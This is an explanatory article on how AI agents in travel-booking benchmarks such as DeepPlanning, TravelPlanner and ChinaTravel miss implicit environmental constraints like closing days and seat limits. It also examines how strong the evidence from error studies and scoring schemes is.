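# Implicit environmental constraints that AI agents miss in booking and itinerary tasks

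## What is an implicit environmental constraint, and how does it differ from a user's requirement?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and acting on them. Trip planning is a common test for agents. A user describes a trip in ordinary language, and the agent searches for flights, hotels and sights, then returns an itinerary or makes the bookings itself. Some conditions on the itinerary come from the user, such as a budget or a hotel's star rating. These are stated requirements, which papers often call explicit constraints. Other conditions come from the environment, which is everything the agent can query or act on, such as flight tables, venue records and booking pages. For example, a flight may have two seats left, or a museum may close on Mondays. These conditions are implicit environmental constraints. They limit which plans anyone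 can carry out, and their particular values appear only in the environment's data.

The agent reaches those data through tool calls. A tool call is one request with arguments, such as two cities and a date, and the environment returns either data or an error. Seats and prices on live booking sites keep changing, so researchers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed, fixed copy of an environment where every agent gets the same data. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives each travel task its own sandbox, which the agent can reach only through nine tools. Each sandbox holds 7,708 records on average, and a museum's closing day is a single entry in one of them.

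### A trip for four in December

Suppose four friends want to travel from Saturday 12 to Monday 14 December 2026. They ask for a three-star hotel with a washing machine, a total under 6,000 yuan and a museum on the last day. The agent's searches turn up two more facts: the cheapest outbound flight has two seats left, and the city's main museum closes on Mondays. (The hotel, the scarce seats and the closed attraction follow examples that Zhang and colleagues give; the dates and prices are hypothetical.)

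| Condition | Where the agent finds it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Four travellers, 12 to 14 December | Request | Other dates, or places for fewer than four |
| Three-star hotel with a washing machine | Request | Hotels that lack either feature |
| Total under 6,000 yuan | Request | Any plan that costs 6,000 yuan or more |
| A museum on the last day | Request | A Monday without a museum |
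| Two seats left on the cheapest outbound flight | Flight table | That flight, for a party of four |
| Main museum closes on Mondays | Attraction record | That museum, on 14 December |

The seat shortage also affects the budget. Suppose the cheapest outbound flight costs 400 yuan per person, the return flight 450, and the hotel 320 yuan per room per night. Four people sharing two rooms for two nights would pay 1,600 + 1,800 + 1,280 = 4,680 yuan, leaving 1,320 for food, tickets and local transport. But that outbound flight doesn't have enough seats for the group. If the next cheapest costs 650 yuan per person, the total rises to 5,680, leaving only 80 yuan per person for three days of meals and everything else. The agent probably has to look at trains or a cheaper hotel because of a seat limit the user never mentioned.

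The museum problem is simpler to fix. The agent has to find another museum that opens on Mondays, because moving the visit to Sunday would avoid the closure but break the friends' request. If the friends had given only the dates, the agent would also have had to work out that 14 December 2026 is a Monday.

The agent must also look up facts for stated requirements, such as whether a hotel has a washing machine, but the user has told it to look for those and hasn't asked about closing days. The two environmental facts are also a problem only for certain trips. Two seats are enough for a couple, and a Monday closure doesn't affect someone who flies home on Sunday. To find the constraint, the agent has to compare the record with the party size or the calendar.

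### The rule and the value

An environmental constraint consists of a general rule and a particular value. The rule might be that a place can be visited only while it is open, or that an agent can book no more seats than a flight has. The value is the particular fact, such as this museum's Monday closure. A language model can learn the rule from the many texts about museums in its training data, and can readily explain that many museums close one day a week. The agent still has to look up this museum's closing day and use it when filling in Monday's timetable. It can fail at either step and still answer every general question about museums correctly.

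DeepPlanning stores the rule and its values separately. Every agent's instructions include the rule that attraction visits must fall within opening hours. The values are in the attraction table, which has two fields for daily opening and closing times and a third, "closing_dates", for regular closing days. If an attraction is open from 09:00 to 17:00 but closed on Mondays, an agent that checks only the daily hours could schedule a visit for 10:00 on Monday and send four people to a closed attraction.

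The agent gets less help with flights. The "seat_status" field marks availability as sufficient, limited or sold out, but the instructions don't say that a flight must have enough seats for the party. The agent must work out that rule itself as well as find the flight's seat status.

### Four things that papers call "implicit"

Papers on agents use "implicit" to mean at least four different things. Handling each one takes different abilities, so a low score on one is weak evidence about the others.

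The December example is about environmental facts, and there are many more kinds than seats and closing days. *WorldTravel* (2026) includes venues that close in the middle of the day and attractions that admit visitors only in timed slots. It also adjusts ticket availability and blocks particular time slots, often until only one valid itinerary remains.

Commonsense rules differ from environmental constraints in that they hold for every trip and the agent needs no tool call to learn them. For example, two activities in a plan must not overlap, because a traveller cannot eat lunch and tour a gallery across town at the same time. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely used benchmark, uses "implicit" for rules of this type, such as the rule that people cannot get to another city without some means of transport.

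Unstated user needs concern the traveler. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a "disabled traveler" to ramps, elevators, wheelchair rentals and accessible restrooms, although the user asks for none of them by name. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a set of 205 simulated tasks mostly unrelated to travel, includes a case that is harder to classify. A user with impaired vision wants help setting up video calls with a grandmother, and the right response includes high contrast, larger fonts and voice guidance. The user never mentions the impairment, but the agent can discover it in the simulated environment, much as it could discover a closing day. The case still belongs with unstated needs because the impairment is a fact about the user.

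Finally, a user may hint at a requirement. In the travel tasks of *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user remarks that a tightly packed schedule makes short transit times preferable, and the agent should infer a preference for direct flights. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports hints in requests that real people wrote. One traveller had children who could not eat spicy food, so the agent should leave out Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. In both cases, the user expresses the requirement indirectly in the request.

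Some papers use the term even more loosely. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) reserves "implicit preferences" for wishes an agent draws out over several turns of conversation. *CARL* (2026), a paper on training models to respect constraints, calls constraints implicit when they are embedded in the input query, which comes close to what other papers mean by explicit.

A practical test is to change one thing and see whether the constraint changes. If the same four friends make the same request for a city where the main museum closes on Tuesdays, the Monday problem disappears, so that constraint is environmental. If a wheelchair user joins the party, step-free access becomes necessary in whichever city they choose, so that need belongs to the user. The ban on overlapping activities applies after either change. A hint becomes a stated requirement if the user rewords the request plainly, even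 though nothing about the traveller or the city has changed.

### TravelPlanner's three classes

Much of the vocabulary comes from TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues released in February 2024. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and a sandbox of nearly four million records that agents search with six tools. Xie and colleagues altered the source data and assigned restaurants and lodgings to cities at random, so a model had to get the values from tool calls and could not rely on remembering real restaurants. TravelPlanner divides the constraints on a plan into three classes.

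| Class | What it contained | How it entered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | No flight or driving information between two cities; no attraction information for a city | No score of its own |
| Commonsense | Eight checks: every item exists in the sandbox; no key information is missing; activities take place in that day's city; the route between cities is reasonable; restaurants do not repeat; attractions do not repeat; modes of transport do not conflict; each stay meets the lodging's minimum number of nights | Commonsense pass rate |
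| Hard | Five user needs: budget, room rules (such as no smoking or no pets), room type, cuisine, and transport (no flights or no self-driving) | Hard constraint pass rate |

The sandbox simulates unavailability by leaving options out of the search results. An agent that searches for flights from Seattle to San Francisco gets an empty result, which might represent a sold-out route, and should then choose another destination or another way to travel. A flight with only two seats left for a party of four is easier to miss than an empty result, because the search succeeds and the flight looks bookable until the agent compares the number of seats with the size of the party.

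Xie and colleagues did not score the environment class separately because, they reasoned, two of the commonsense checks already capture its effects. When a city lacks transport or attractions, agents typically invent an entry or give no answer, and so fail either the check that every item exists in the sandbox or the check for missing information. But agents also fail those checks for other reasons. Some used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys even though they had the correct data. TravelPlanner's results therefore don't show how often agents miss environmental constraints.

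The December problem could not arise in TravelPlanner, because its flight records hold times and prices but no seat counts, and its attraction records hold addresses and coordinates but no opening hours. Its closest equivalent to a closing day is the minimum stay, which varies by lodging. The user does not mention it, and the agent can learn it only from the data. That makes it an environmental constraint by the definition above, but Xie and colleagues classed it as commonsense. They were thinking more of the general rule (respect the minimum stay) than of the specific value (this flat requires three nights).

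The benchmark became known for the 0.6% success rate of an agent built on GPT-4-Turbo, which alternated between written reasoning and tool calls and completed 6 of the 1,000 tasks in the test set. The four other models in the same set-up completed none. Most of the agent's failed attempts were partly successful. It delivered a plan for 93.1% of requests and passed 63.3% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 2.0% of its plans passed all eight. It did worse on individual user requirements, meeting 10.5% of them, and 5.5% of its plans met every requirement that applied. Because the 0.6% counts only tasks that passed every check, it measures success on the whole task, not how often agents overlook facts in the data.

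That score is now out of date. According to Shao and colleagues, a method that paired a language model with a formal solver passed 97% of TravelPlanner's tasks within months. The division into commonsense and hard constraints is still in use, and *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026) reports pass rates for both.

Later benchmarks added the facts that TravelPlanner lacked, but they also classified constraints differently. The sandbox that Shao and colleagues built in December 2024 holds opening hours for 3,413 attractions and 4,655 restaurants. Its evaluator applies 25 "environmental constraints", which include visiting during opening hours and not eating at the same restaurant twice. Xie and colleagues count the restaurant rule as commonsense. In DeepPlanning, by Zhang and colleagues, a museum visit on a closing day lowers the *commonsense* score. Anyone comparing results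 across these benchmarks therefore has to look at the individual checks, not just the class names. *ATLAS* (2025), a multi-agent planning system, avoids the naming problem by prompting a model to list both the constraints that the user specifies and those it can infer from the information retrieved so far.

DeepPlanning (January 2026) adds environmental constraints to its tasks in a separate step, after setting the cities, the dates and the user's requirements. These constraints are facts that an agent can discover only through a tool call, such as a closed attraction or a flight with few tickets left. Based on an analysis of failed plans, DeepPlanning reports that agents find these facts harder to detect than the user's requirements.

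## How strong is the evidence that agents miss these constraints more often?

Agents clearly broke environmental constraints often in early 2026. The evidence that they broke them at a higher rate than they broke stated requirements is much weaker. Most of it comes from DeepPlanning, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in January 2026 and described in a paper in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. Their claim rests on 140 failed runs of a single model. Judging it requires knowing how they built the tasks, because the design determines which mistakes an agent can make and which ones the scoring can catch.

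### How DeepPlanning builds a task

The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In a travel task, the agent searches seven tables of data and writes an itinerary timed to the minute, with itemised costs. In a shopping task, it fills a cart at the lowest possible price, using 15 tools and a much smaller database, which averages 171 records.

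Zhang and colleagues made the tasks in three stages, starting with the databases and the tools that query them. The travel records are real data on popular tourist cities in China, taken from the booking site Fliggy, the mapping service Amap and web searches. The shopping records are synthetic, which let the team control each task's complexity.

The second stage adds conditions in layers. A travel task starts with only a departure city, a destination and a date. The next layer adds the user's requirements, such as a flight that leaves after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby. The generator then adds environmental constraints, such as a key attraction that is closed on the planned day or a limited number of tickets on a flight. Finally, it adjusts the candidate records until exactly one optimal solution remains, and a language model writes the conversational request that the agent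 will see.

In the third stage, human experts revised the requests so that the language was natural and the logic clear, and made sure that every task had a solution an agent could reach.

This procedure makes environmental constraints matter far more often than they would on an ordinary trip. In DeepPlanning, a museum's closure falls on the planned day because the generator put it there. That is sensible in a test, but it means the error counts don't show how often an agent would send a traveller to a closed museum. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic requests may differ from those of real users, which is a related limitation.

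### How the scoring treats a closed museum

A language model, Qwen-Plus-2507, first converts each itinerary into a fixed format. Code then checks the result and produces two scores. The Personalized Score is 1 if the plan meets all of the user's requirements and 0 otherwise. The Commonsense Score covers everything else, with 21 checkpoints grouped into eight dimensions. A plan earns one eighth of a point for each dimension in which it passes every checkpoint.

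| Dimension | Checkpoints | What the checks need from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Route consistency | 3 | Little: length of trip, return to the starting city, connected transfers |
| Sandbox compliance | 4 | Whether each hotel, attraction, restaurant and transport service exists |
| Itinerary structure | 4 | Little: a place to sleep each night, enough meals and sights |
| Time feasibility | 2 | Transfer times; the ban on overlaps needs only the plan |
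| Business hours | 3 | Attraction hours, restaurant hours and closing days |
| Duration rationality | 2 | Minimum and maximum visit times for attractions |
| Cost calculation | 1 | Little beyond the prices already in the plan |
| Activity diversity | 2 | Little: no monotonous run of meals or attractions |

Only the business hours dimension is devoted entirely to environmental constraints like the one in the December example. Visit durations are also constraints of this kind, because the agent can learn only from a venue's record that a visit should last, for example, two to four hours. Most of the other checkpoints test general planning rules.

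The two scores penalise single mistakes differently. Suppose an agent plans the December trip perfectly, except that it sends the four friends to the closed museum on Monday. It fails one dimension out of eight, so its Commonsense Score is 87.5% and its Personalized Score is still 100%. If it instead chooses an open museum but a hotel without a washing machine, the Commonsense Score is 100% and the Personalized Score is zero. DeepPlanning also averages the two into a Composite Score, which would be 93.75% for the first plan and 50% for the second. Case accuracy, the strictest measure, is zero for both plans because it requires 100% on both scores.

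Mistakes about limited seats are harder to detect with this scheme. None of the 21 checkpoints mentions seat availability, and the transport check only tests whether the flight or train exists in the database. An agent that put four people on a flight with two seats left could therefore still get a full Commonsense Score. A personalised check might catch the mistake in some tasks, such as when the user wants the cheapest flight that the whole group can take, but the published checks don't guarantee it.

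### Scores from January and March 2026

In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, had the best travel result, with 35.0% case accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' updated leaderboard of 3 March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.5%. All scores are averages over four runs, and the travel scores combine both languages.

| Model | Month | Commonsense | Personalized | Travel case accuracy |
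|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | January 2026 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | January 2026 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | January 2026 | 67.5% | 58.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | March 2026 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, without thinking | March 2026 | 83.6% | 79.9% | 26.3% |

"Thinking", which here means writing out reasoning before acting, more than tripled the case accuracy of Opus 4.5. Eight of the 25 model configurations in the January table scored 0.0% on travel.

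Later scores are scarcer. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 41.5% by June 2026. That figure is probably an average over travel and shopping, because the site's 34.3% for a Qwen3.5 model is close to the March leaderboard's combined averages for Qwen-3.5-Plus (35.9% with thinking and 37.6% without) and well above that model's travel accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 58.9% on the same combined measure in March. Neither number is an upper limit on what agents can do in December 2026, since the jump from 35.0% to 61.5% took about two months and the March leaderboard predates many newer models.

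### What Zhang and colleagues found in 140 failed runs

The claim about environmental constraints comes from a separate error study. Zhang and colleagues labelled the mistakes in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, 80 from travel tasks and 60 from shopping tasks. They used six error codes, divided into three groups.

| Code | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1, insufficient search | The agent never looks up a fact that it needs | It skips the travel time between two places |
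| A2, tool misuse | The agent picks the wrong tool or sends malformed arguments | It gives coordinates with the wrong precision |
| A3, fact displacement | The agent retrieves a fact and then misstates it | A price of 100 yuan becomes 150 |
| B1, explicit constraint | The plan breaks a stated requirement | The user wanted a three-star hotel |
| B2, implicit constraint | The plan conflicts with common sense or with the environment | Four people book a flight with two tickets left |
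| C, global optimization | The parts of the plan do not fit together | Two activities overlap, or the agent misses the cheapest coupon combination |

The paper reports 86 implicit errors (B2) in the travel runs and 21 in the shopping runs. Global errors were the most frequent type, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. One run can contain several errors, so some of the 80 travel runs may not have had an implicit error. The paper charts the distribution of B1 errors but doesn't discuss their total in the text.

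In the published scores, Opus 4.5 with thinking failed 77.3% of its travel runs and broke at least one of the user's requirements in 29.1% of all runs, so about 38% of its failures included a broken requirement. If the 80 annotated runs were typical, the agent broke a user requirement in roughly 30 of them and failed only the Commonsense checks in the other 50. Some of those 30 probably belong under A or C in the error study, because an agent can book the wrong hotel when it never searched for the right one.

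### Why the counts do not give an error rate

Comparing difficulty requires knowing how many chances the agent had to make each kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues don't report this, which is the study's most serious weakness.

Their sample itinerary, a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people, has five attractions, three restaurant meals and two trains. All eight venues have opening hours, the five attractions also have possible closing days and recommended visit times, and each train must have enough seats. That makes 20 facts that could have ruined the plan. For example, the travellers reach the Nanjing Museum at 08:37, so the agent has them wait until it opens at 09:00.

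Suppose such a trip involves 20 environmental facts, the user states five requirements, and the agent misses 5% of each. Over 80 runs, it would miss 80 of 1,600 environmental facts and 20 of 400 requirements. The environmental errors would outnumber the others four to one even though both kinds of constraint were equally hard.

Most of those 20 facts are arguably harmless. Nearly every attraction is open at 11:00, so an agent that never checks will usually be right, and only the facts that rule out its first choice really test it. If each task had two such facts, 80 runs would offer 160 chances to fail. All 86 implicit errors together would then imply a failure rate of about 54%, compared with 5% if all 20 facts are counted. Both figures are hypothetical, but they show that the same error count is compatible with environmental constraints being very hard or quite easy for agents.

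Looking only at failures, a common complaint about such studies, is less serious for travel than it sounds. A successful run has passed every check, so it contains no detectable errors of either type, and adding the successes would leave the ratio of B1 to B2 about the same. The seat shortage is again the exception, because a run could overbook a flight and still count as a success, and nobody would then have examined it.

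### What the "implicit" code includes

The B2 code covers violations of common sense as well as of environmental constraints, so even a correct B2 rate would not show how often agents miss these constraints. An agent that schedules a visit on a closing day gets the same label as one whose plan would make no sense in any city. The 86 travel errors could be mostly missed closures, mostly bad general judgement, or a mixture. Qi and colleagues avoid part of this problem in TREK by scoring nine constraint dimensions separately.

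The code also misses some environmental errors. Zhang and colleagues reserve group B for cases where the agent had access to the correct information. If the agent never opened the museum's record, the error would fit A1 better, even though the plan would still send the friends to a closed museum. The number of plans that broke an environmental constraint may therefore be higher than the B2 count.

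The mismatch is larger in shopping, where the environmental constraints that the generator adds are combinatorial. For example, coupon rules can make a cart that seems more expensive the cheapest after discounts. When an agent misses the best combination of products and coupons, Zhang and colleagues count the error under C. The 21 implicit errors in shopping are therefore weak evidence about whether agents notice the constraints that the benchmark added, and adding them to the 86 from travel would combine counts of two different things.

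Another problem with the shopping runs is that some of those counted as failures in January may have been correct. In March, Zhang and colleagues revised several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in some others. The shopping accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, the model in the error study, then rose from 45.0% to 51.4%. The travel scores didn't change, so the travel half of the study is better evidence.

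### The agent's instructions already contain most of the rules

These constraints are called implicit because the user's request doesn't state them, but they may appear elsewhere in what the agent reads. Besides the rule about opening hours, DeepPlanning's instructions include the one-to-two-hour limit for meals, the ban on overlaps and the buffer to leave after a flight lands. They also tell the agent that its plan will be evaluated on these rules. So an agent that books the museum for Monday has usually received the rule but failed to find or apply the museum's opening hours.

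Seats are the exception because the instructions have no rule about them, and the tool descriptions make seat availability even less prominent for flights. The train search description lists remaining seats among the data returned, but the flight search description lists times, airports, cabin class, price and aircraft type, followed by "etc." If an agent does find the flight's seat field and it reads "Limited", the agent can't tell whether there are enough seats for four people, whereas the train field can hold an exact count.

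The paper's two standard examples, the closed attraction and the scarce tickets, test different abilities. A failure on tickets could reflect an unclear data field as much as poor planning, and the B2 total does not separate the two.

The errors that Zhang and colleagues studied came from one model, Opus 4.5 with thinking, and may not represent those of other models. Opus 4.5 made about 73 tool calls per travel task, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, which did best, made about 224. Opus 4.5's errors may be typical of agents that search less. A more thorough agent might notice more closures and still struggle to fit everything into a day.

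### What the published scores can add

Comparing the Commonsense Score directly with the Personalized Score doesn't show whether agents miss environmental constraints more often than user requirements, because only the Commonsense Score gives partial credit. A plan that fails one of the eight commonsense dimensions keeps 87.5%, while a plan that breaks one of six personalized requirements gets zero. In the main results, the Commonsense Score is higher in 22 of the 25 January configurations, but this difference in scoring means that the result isn't evidence that agents handle the environment better than the user's wishes.

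Case accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The Personalized Score is the share of runs that met every stated requirement, and case accuracy is the share that also passed every Commonsense check. The difference between them is the share of runs that met every stated requirement but failed a Commonsense check. For GPT-5.2, this is 83.3 − 35.0 = 48.3%. Only 16.7% of its runs broke a stated requirement. Some of those runs also failed a Commonsense check, so the share of all runs that failed one is between 48.3% and 65.0%.

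| Model | Runs that broke a stated requirement | Runs that failed a Commonsense check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (January 2026) | 16.7% | 48.3% to 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking (January 2026) | 29.1% | 48.2% to 77.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, without thinking (March 2026) | 20.1% | 53.6% to 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort (March 2026) | 19.7% | 18.8% to 38.5% |

In the first three rows, Commonsense failures are more common by a factor of at least 1.7. This supports the claim better than the raw scores do, and unlike the error study, it covers several models and all their runs. But it still doesn't isolate environmental constraints, because an agent can fail a Commonsense check with a single wrong sum in the budget, and 21 checkpoints give it many ways to fail.

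The last row looks different, because Claude Opus 4.6 may have failed the Commonsense checks only about one to two times as often as it broke the user's requirements. Its case accuracy was 38.8 points higher than Opus 4.5's. Of those points, 9.4 come from fewer runs that broke a requirement, and 29.4 come from fewer runs that met every requirement but failed a Commonsense check. Much of Opus 4.5's difficulty with those checks was gone one version later, so it would be unwise to treat the January pattern as permanent in language models.

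Opus 4.6's remaining failures were also concentrated in fewer runs. Its average Commonsense Score is slightly below GPT-5.2's, although it completed far more tasks. At most 38.5% of its runs failed any Commonsense check, so those runs must have failed nearly three dimensions each on average, compared with fewer than two for GPT-5.2. Some runs may have gone badly wrong or produced no usable plan, rather than missing one closing day in an otherwise sound itinerary, but the leaderboard doesn't give the causes.

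These figures measure how often plans break constraints, not whether agents noticed them. An agent may read that a museum closes on Mondays, try to rearrange the trip and fail. In *WorldTravel*, where agents had to schedule many interlocking visits, feasibility on the most tightly coupled tasks reached only 36.67% in February 2026, even when the agent received every parameter. The finding that plans often break environmental constraints therefore does not by itself show that these constraints are "harder to detect".

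### A controlled comparison from household robots

The cleanest way to compare stated and unstated constraints is a matched pair, two versions of one task that differ only in whether the request states the constraint. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used this design with simulated household robots. A one-armed robot had to complete chores without causing fire, flooding, injury, damage to objects or food contamination. The instructions included the safety rules in one version and described only the chore in the other.

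OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 28.0% of attempts with the rules stated and 1.3% without them. GPT-5 mini fell from 24.0% to zero, and Qwen 3 Instruct 30B from 20.0% to zero. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with two other prompting structures, and its scores without stated rules stayed below 3%, so the result doesn't depend on one way of setting up the agent.

Their measure, the constraint-based success rate, counts a task as failed if the robot breaks even one safety rule, whether or not it finishes the chore. This is as strict as DeepPlanning's case accuracy. The sample is small, with five tasks for each of five hazards. Over three runs, o4-mini's rates correspond to 21 successes in 75 attempts with the rules and one in 75 without them. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but 25 tasks are too few to show how the effect varies by type of constraint.

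Two details make the gap harder to interpret. Some of the safety rules have numerical limits, such as closing a tap within three steps of opening it. A robot that hasn't been told the limit could sensibly close the tap and still fail because it took too many steps. Removing the rules also reduced the share of ordinary sub-goals that o4-mini completed, from 43.7% to 27.9%. The longer instructions may therefore have helped with the chore itself, for instance by making the robot plan its movements more carefully.

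The larger difference from booking is the kind of information the robot lacks. Kim and colleagues withheld general safety rules, which a language model might know from its training, and the robot didn't need to look up a value in a database. SPOC is therefore a fairly good analogy for the scarce flight, where DeepPlanning's instructions omit the rule about seats, but a poor one for the Monday closure, where they include the rule and the agent must look up the day.

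SPOC does include a smaller test of how having to find things out affects success. Its robot normally has to go from container to container to find an object. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 mini jump directly to any object, with the safety rules stated, its success rate rose from 24.0% to 36.0%. Having to search therefore lowered success by 12 points, while leaving out the rules lowered it by 24, so the unstated rule was the bigger obstacle, at least in a kitchen.

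### Booking by conversation

*Bridging Reasoning and Action* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is closer to booking in subject but not in method. It examined dialogue systems that book hotels, trains and other services over several turns. The researchers used two collections of dialogues: MultiWOZ 2.1, with more than 10,000 conversations in seven domains, and Frames, in which the parts of a trip depend more closely on each other. They ran the systems on 50 user goals sampled from each collection, which gave 250 dialogues per collection, and attributed each failure to a missing explicit or implicit constraint.

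Systems trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful dialogues, often missed both explicit and implicit constraints. Those built on language models did better on explicit constraints but remained unreliable on implicit ones. The contrast was clearest in CAPID, which specialises in tracking what the user has said. It missed relatively few explicit constraints but many implicit ones. This would be expected if recording a request and working out its unstated constraints were separate skills.

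Zhao and colleagues use "implicit" for constraints that need common sense, reasoning about time or a link between two bookings. Their example is that hotel check-in must come after the flight arrives. In one dialogue, the user takes a train on Wednesday, and the system should infer that the hotel booking is also for Wednesday. Neither case involves a surprising fact in a venue's record. The study also has the main weakness of the DeepPlanning study, because Zhao and colleagues report shares of failures without the number of constraints of each kind. The language models they used, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen1.5-14B, were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

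One example in the paper resembles the December museum case. A user wanted a vegetarian restaurant in the centre that was open after 21:00, and the system booked one that closed at 20:30, even though its reply mentioned the closing time. Zhao and colleagues classed this as a constraint violation, one of three error types they labelled by hand in dialogues from 200 user goals. Constraint violations affected 17.0% of the dialogues, and 5.0% after they added a second language model to check the first one's conclusions. In the restaurant example, the user had stated the time requirement and the system had the restaurant's hours, so stating a constraint did not ensure that the system compared it with the data.

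### Agents also fail on requirements they have understood

The restaurant case points to a problem with the comparison. To meet most stated requirements, such as a hotel with a washing machine, an agent also needs a fact from the environment. If agents are much better at stated requirements, they should be able to both read the request and apply it to the records.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues, a different group at Nanjing University, tested these two steps separately on TravelPlanner data in a 2026 workshop paper, *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*. In the first step, GPT-4o extracted the user's constraints with 99.89% accuracy and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with 99.78%. The few mistakes involved confusingly worded sentences, such as one that asked for accommodation that was "neither shared nor subject to visitor restrictions" and also for private rooms. However, TravelPlanner's requests draw on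 a small, fixed set of constraint types, and the models had more trouble with varied and open-ended wording.

The models did much worse on the second step. They received a list of places to stay and had to select all those that matched the user's room type and house rules. GPT-4o chose exactly the right set in 9% of cases, and in 18% when the prompt also listed the constraints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 10% and 24% of cases, respectively.

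Exact matches understate what a travel agent could do, because a trip needs only one suitable hotel, not a complete list. Precision is more relevant, and pooled over all cases, between 65% and 76% of the places the models selected met the requirements. Roughly a quarter to a third of their choices therefore broke something the user had said, which shows that models often fail to satisfy even stated requirements. *Mind the Gap* left out the minimum stay, the only lodging condition in TravelPlanner that qualifies as environmental, so it can't show whether the models would have done worse on that.

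Agents can also fail to use information they have found when they write full plans. *PIVOT* (2026), which describes a method for repairing agents' plans, includes a seven-day trip from Chongqing to Zhengzhou. The user asked for the highest-rated Home Inn hotel. The agent's search returned that hotel, rated 4.9, but the agent booked a lower-rated one. It also left out attractions that the user had named, although it had found them. The agent failed to meet stated requirements despite having all the necessary data, much as an agent might read about a Monday closure and book Monday anyway.

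### The ranking changes with the benchmark

*Mind the Gap* also compares results from TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel, which is a more direct test than its hotel experiment. Both benchmarks report the share of individual checks that agents passed, separately for the user's requirements and for everything else. Partial credit favors neither group, so the figures are more comparable than DeepPlanning's two scores. The table covers ReAct, a plain agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and LLM-Modulo, in which a program checks each draft and returns the errors for the model to repair.

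| Benchmark, method and model | Commonsense or environmental checks passed | User requirements passed |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, ReAct, GPT-4-Turbo | 61.1% | 15.2% |
| TravelPlanner, LLM-Modulo, GPT-4-Turbo | 89.2% | 62.1% |
| ChinaTravel, ReAct, GPT-4o | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| ChinaTravel, LLM-Modulo, GPT-4o | 87.2% | 92.9% |

The user's requirements were much harder than the other checks on TravelPlanner, but easier on ChinaTravel. The models differ a little, but the order reverses for both methods, which suggests that the benchmarks are responsible. ChinaTravel's checks include opening hours and the timing of each move between places. TravelPlanner has no opening hours, and many of its commonsense checks are easy to pass.

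The reversal fits the idea that environmental facts cause trouble, because the class of checks that contains them is harder only on the benchmark that has many of them. But it could equally arise because TravelPlanner's user requirements are more demanding. Its budget limit, for example, depends on every choice in the plan. Either way, agents don't consistently find unstated constraints harder than stated ones across benchmarks, even with the same method. Which kind is harder depends on which constraints the designers chose, how many checks they wrote for each, and how often a careless plan would satisfy them by luck.

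## At which step is the constraint lost, and what does the faulty plan look like?

An itinerary that sends travelers to a museum on a day it's closed doesn't show how the mistake happened. The agent may never have opened the museum's record, or it may have opened it and overlooked the closing day. An agent can lose a constraint at any of six steps: finding the fact, reading it, comparing it with the trip, copying it correctly into the plan, respecting it through later changes, and checking that it still holds at the time of purchase.

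The table follows the December trip through the six steps. It adds one more hypothetical fact, a restaurant that closes from 14:00 to 17:00.

| Step | Mistake on the December trip | What the finished plan shows | What the tool calls show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find | The agent puts the main museum on Monday without looking it up | A museum visit on Monday at 10:00 | No query for the museum |
| 2. Read | It opens the museum's record, uses the daily hours and overlooks the closing day | The same visit | A record that includes the Monday closure |
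| 3. Compare | It reads that a flight has two seats left but doesn't compare that with the party size | Four people on the flight, perhaps beside a note about two seats | The seat count |
| 4. Copy | It gives the restaurant's hours as 11:00 to 21:00 and schedules lunch at 14:30 | A lunch that fits the hours in the plan | Hours that differ from those in the plan |
| 5. Keep | It schedules lunch at 12:30, then moves it to 14:30 to fit in another visit | Lunch during the closure | The correct hours |
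| 6. Recheck | The flight has four seats left when the agent searches and two when it pays | A plan that was correct when the agent wrote it | An old seat count and no later query |

### What a reader can see in the plan

When an agent schedules a museum visit on a day the museum is closed, the plan looks the same whether the agent overlooked the closing day or never opened the record. A reader who knows the museum's hours can see that the visit is impossible, but not why the agent scheduled it, and a reader who doesn't know the hours will see nothing wrong. The only mistakes a reader can spot without outside data are contradictions within the plan, such as a booking for four passengers beside a note that two seats are left. A misstated fact is harder to catch, because the plan includes false information that supports it, such as opening hours that seem to justify a lunch booking.

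Even a comparison with the correct hours can miss errors. *TravelEval* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, counts a visit as violating an attraction's opening hours only if the attraction is closed for the whole visit. A visit from 16:30 to 18:00 at a museum that closes at 17:00 isn't counted as a violation, although the visitors would have to leave after half an hour.

The tool calls show whether the agent retrieved a fact, but not always how it used it. If the agent retrieved the museum's record but still planned a visit for Monday, when the museum is closed, it may have overlooked the closing day or read it without connecting it to the date of the visit. The agent's written reasoning can show which happened if it mentions the closing day; otherwise, the cause remains uncertain.

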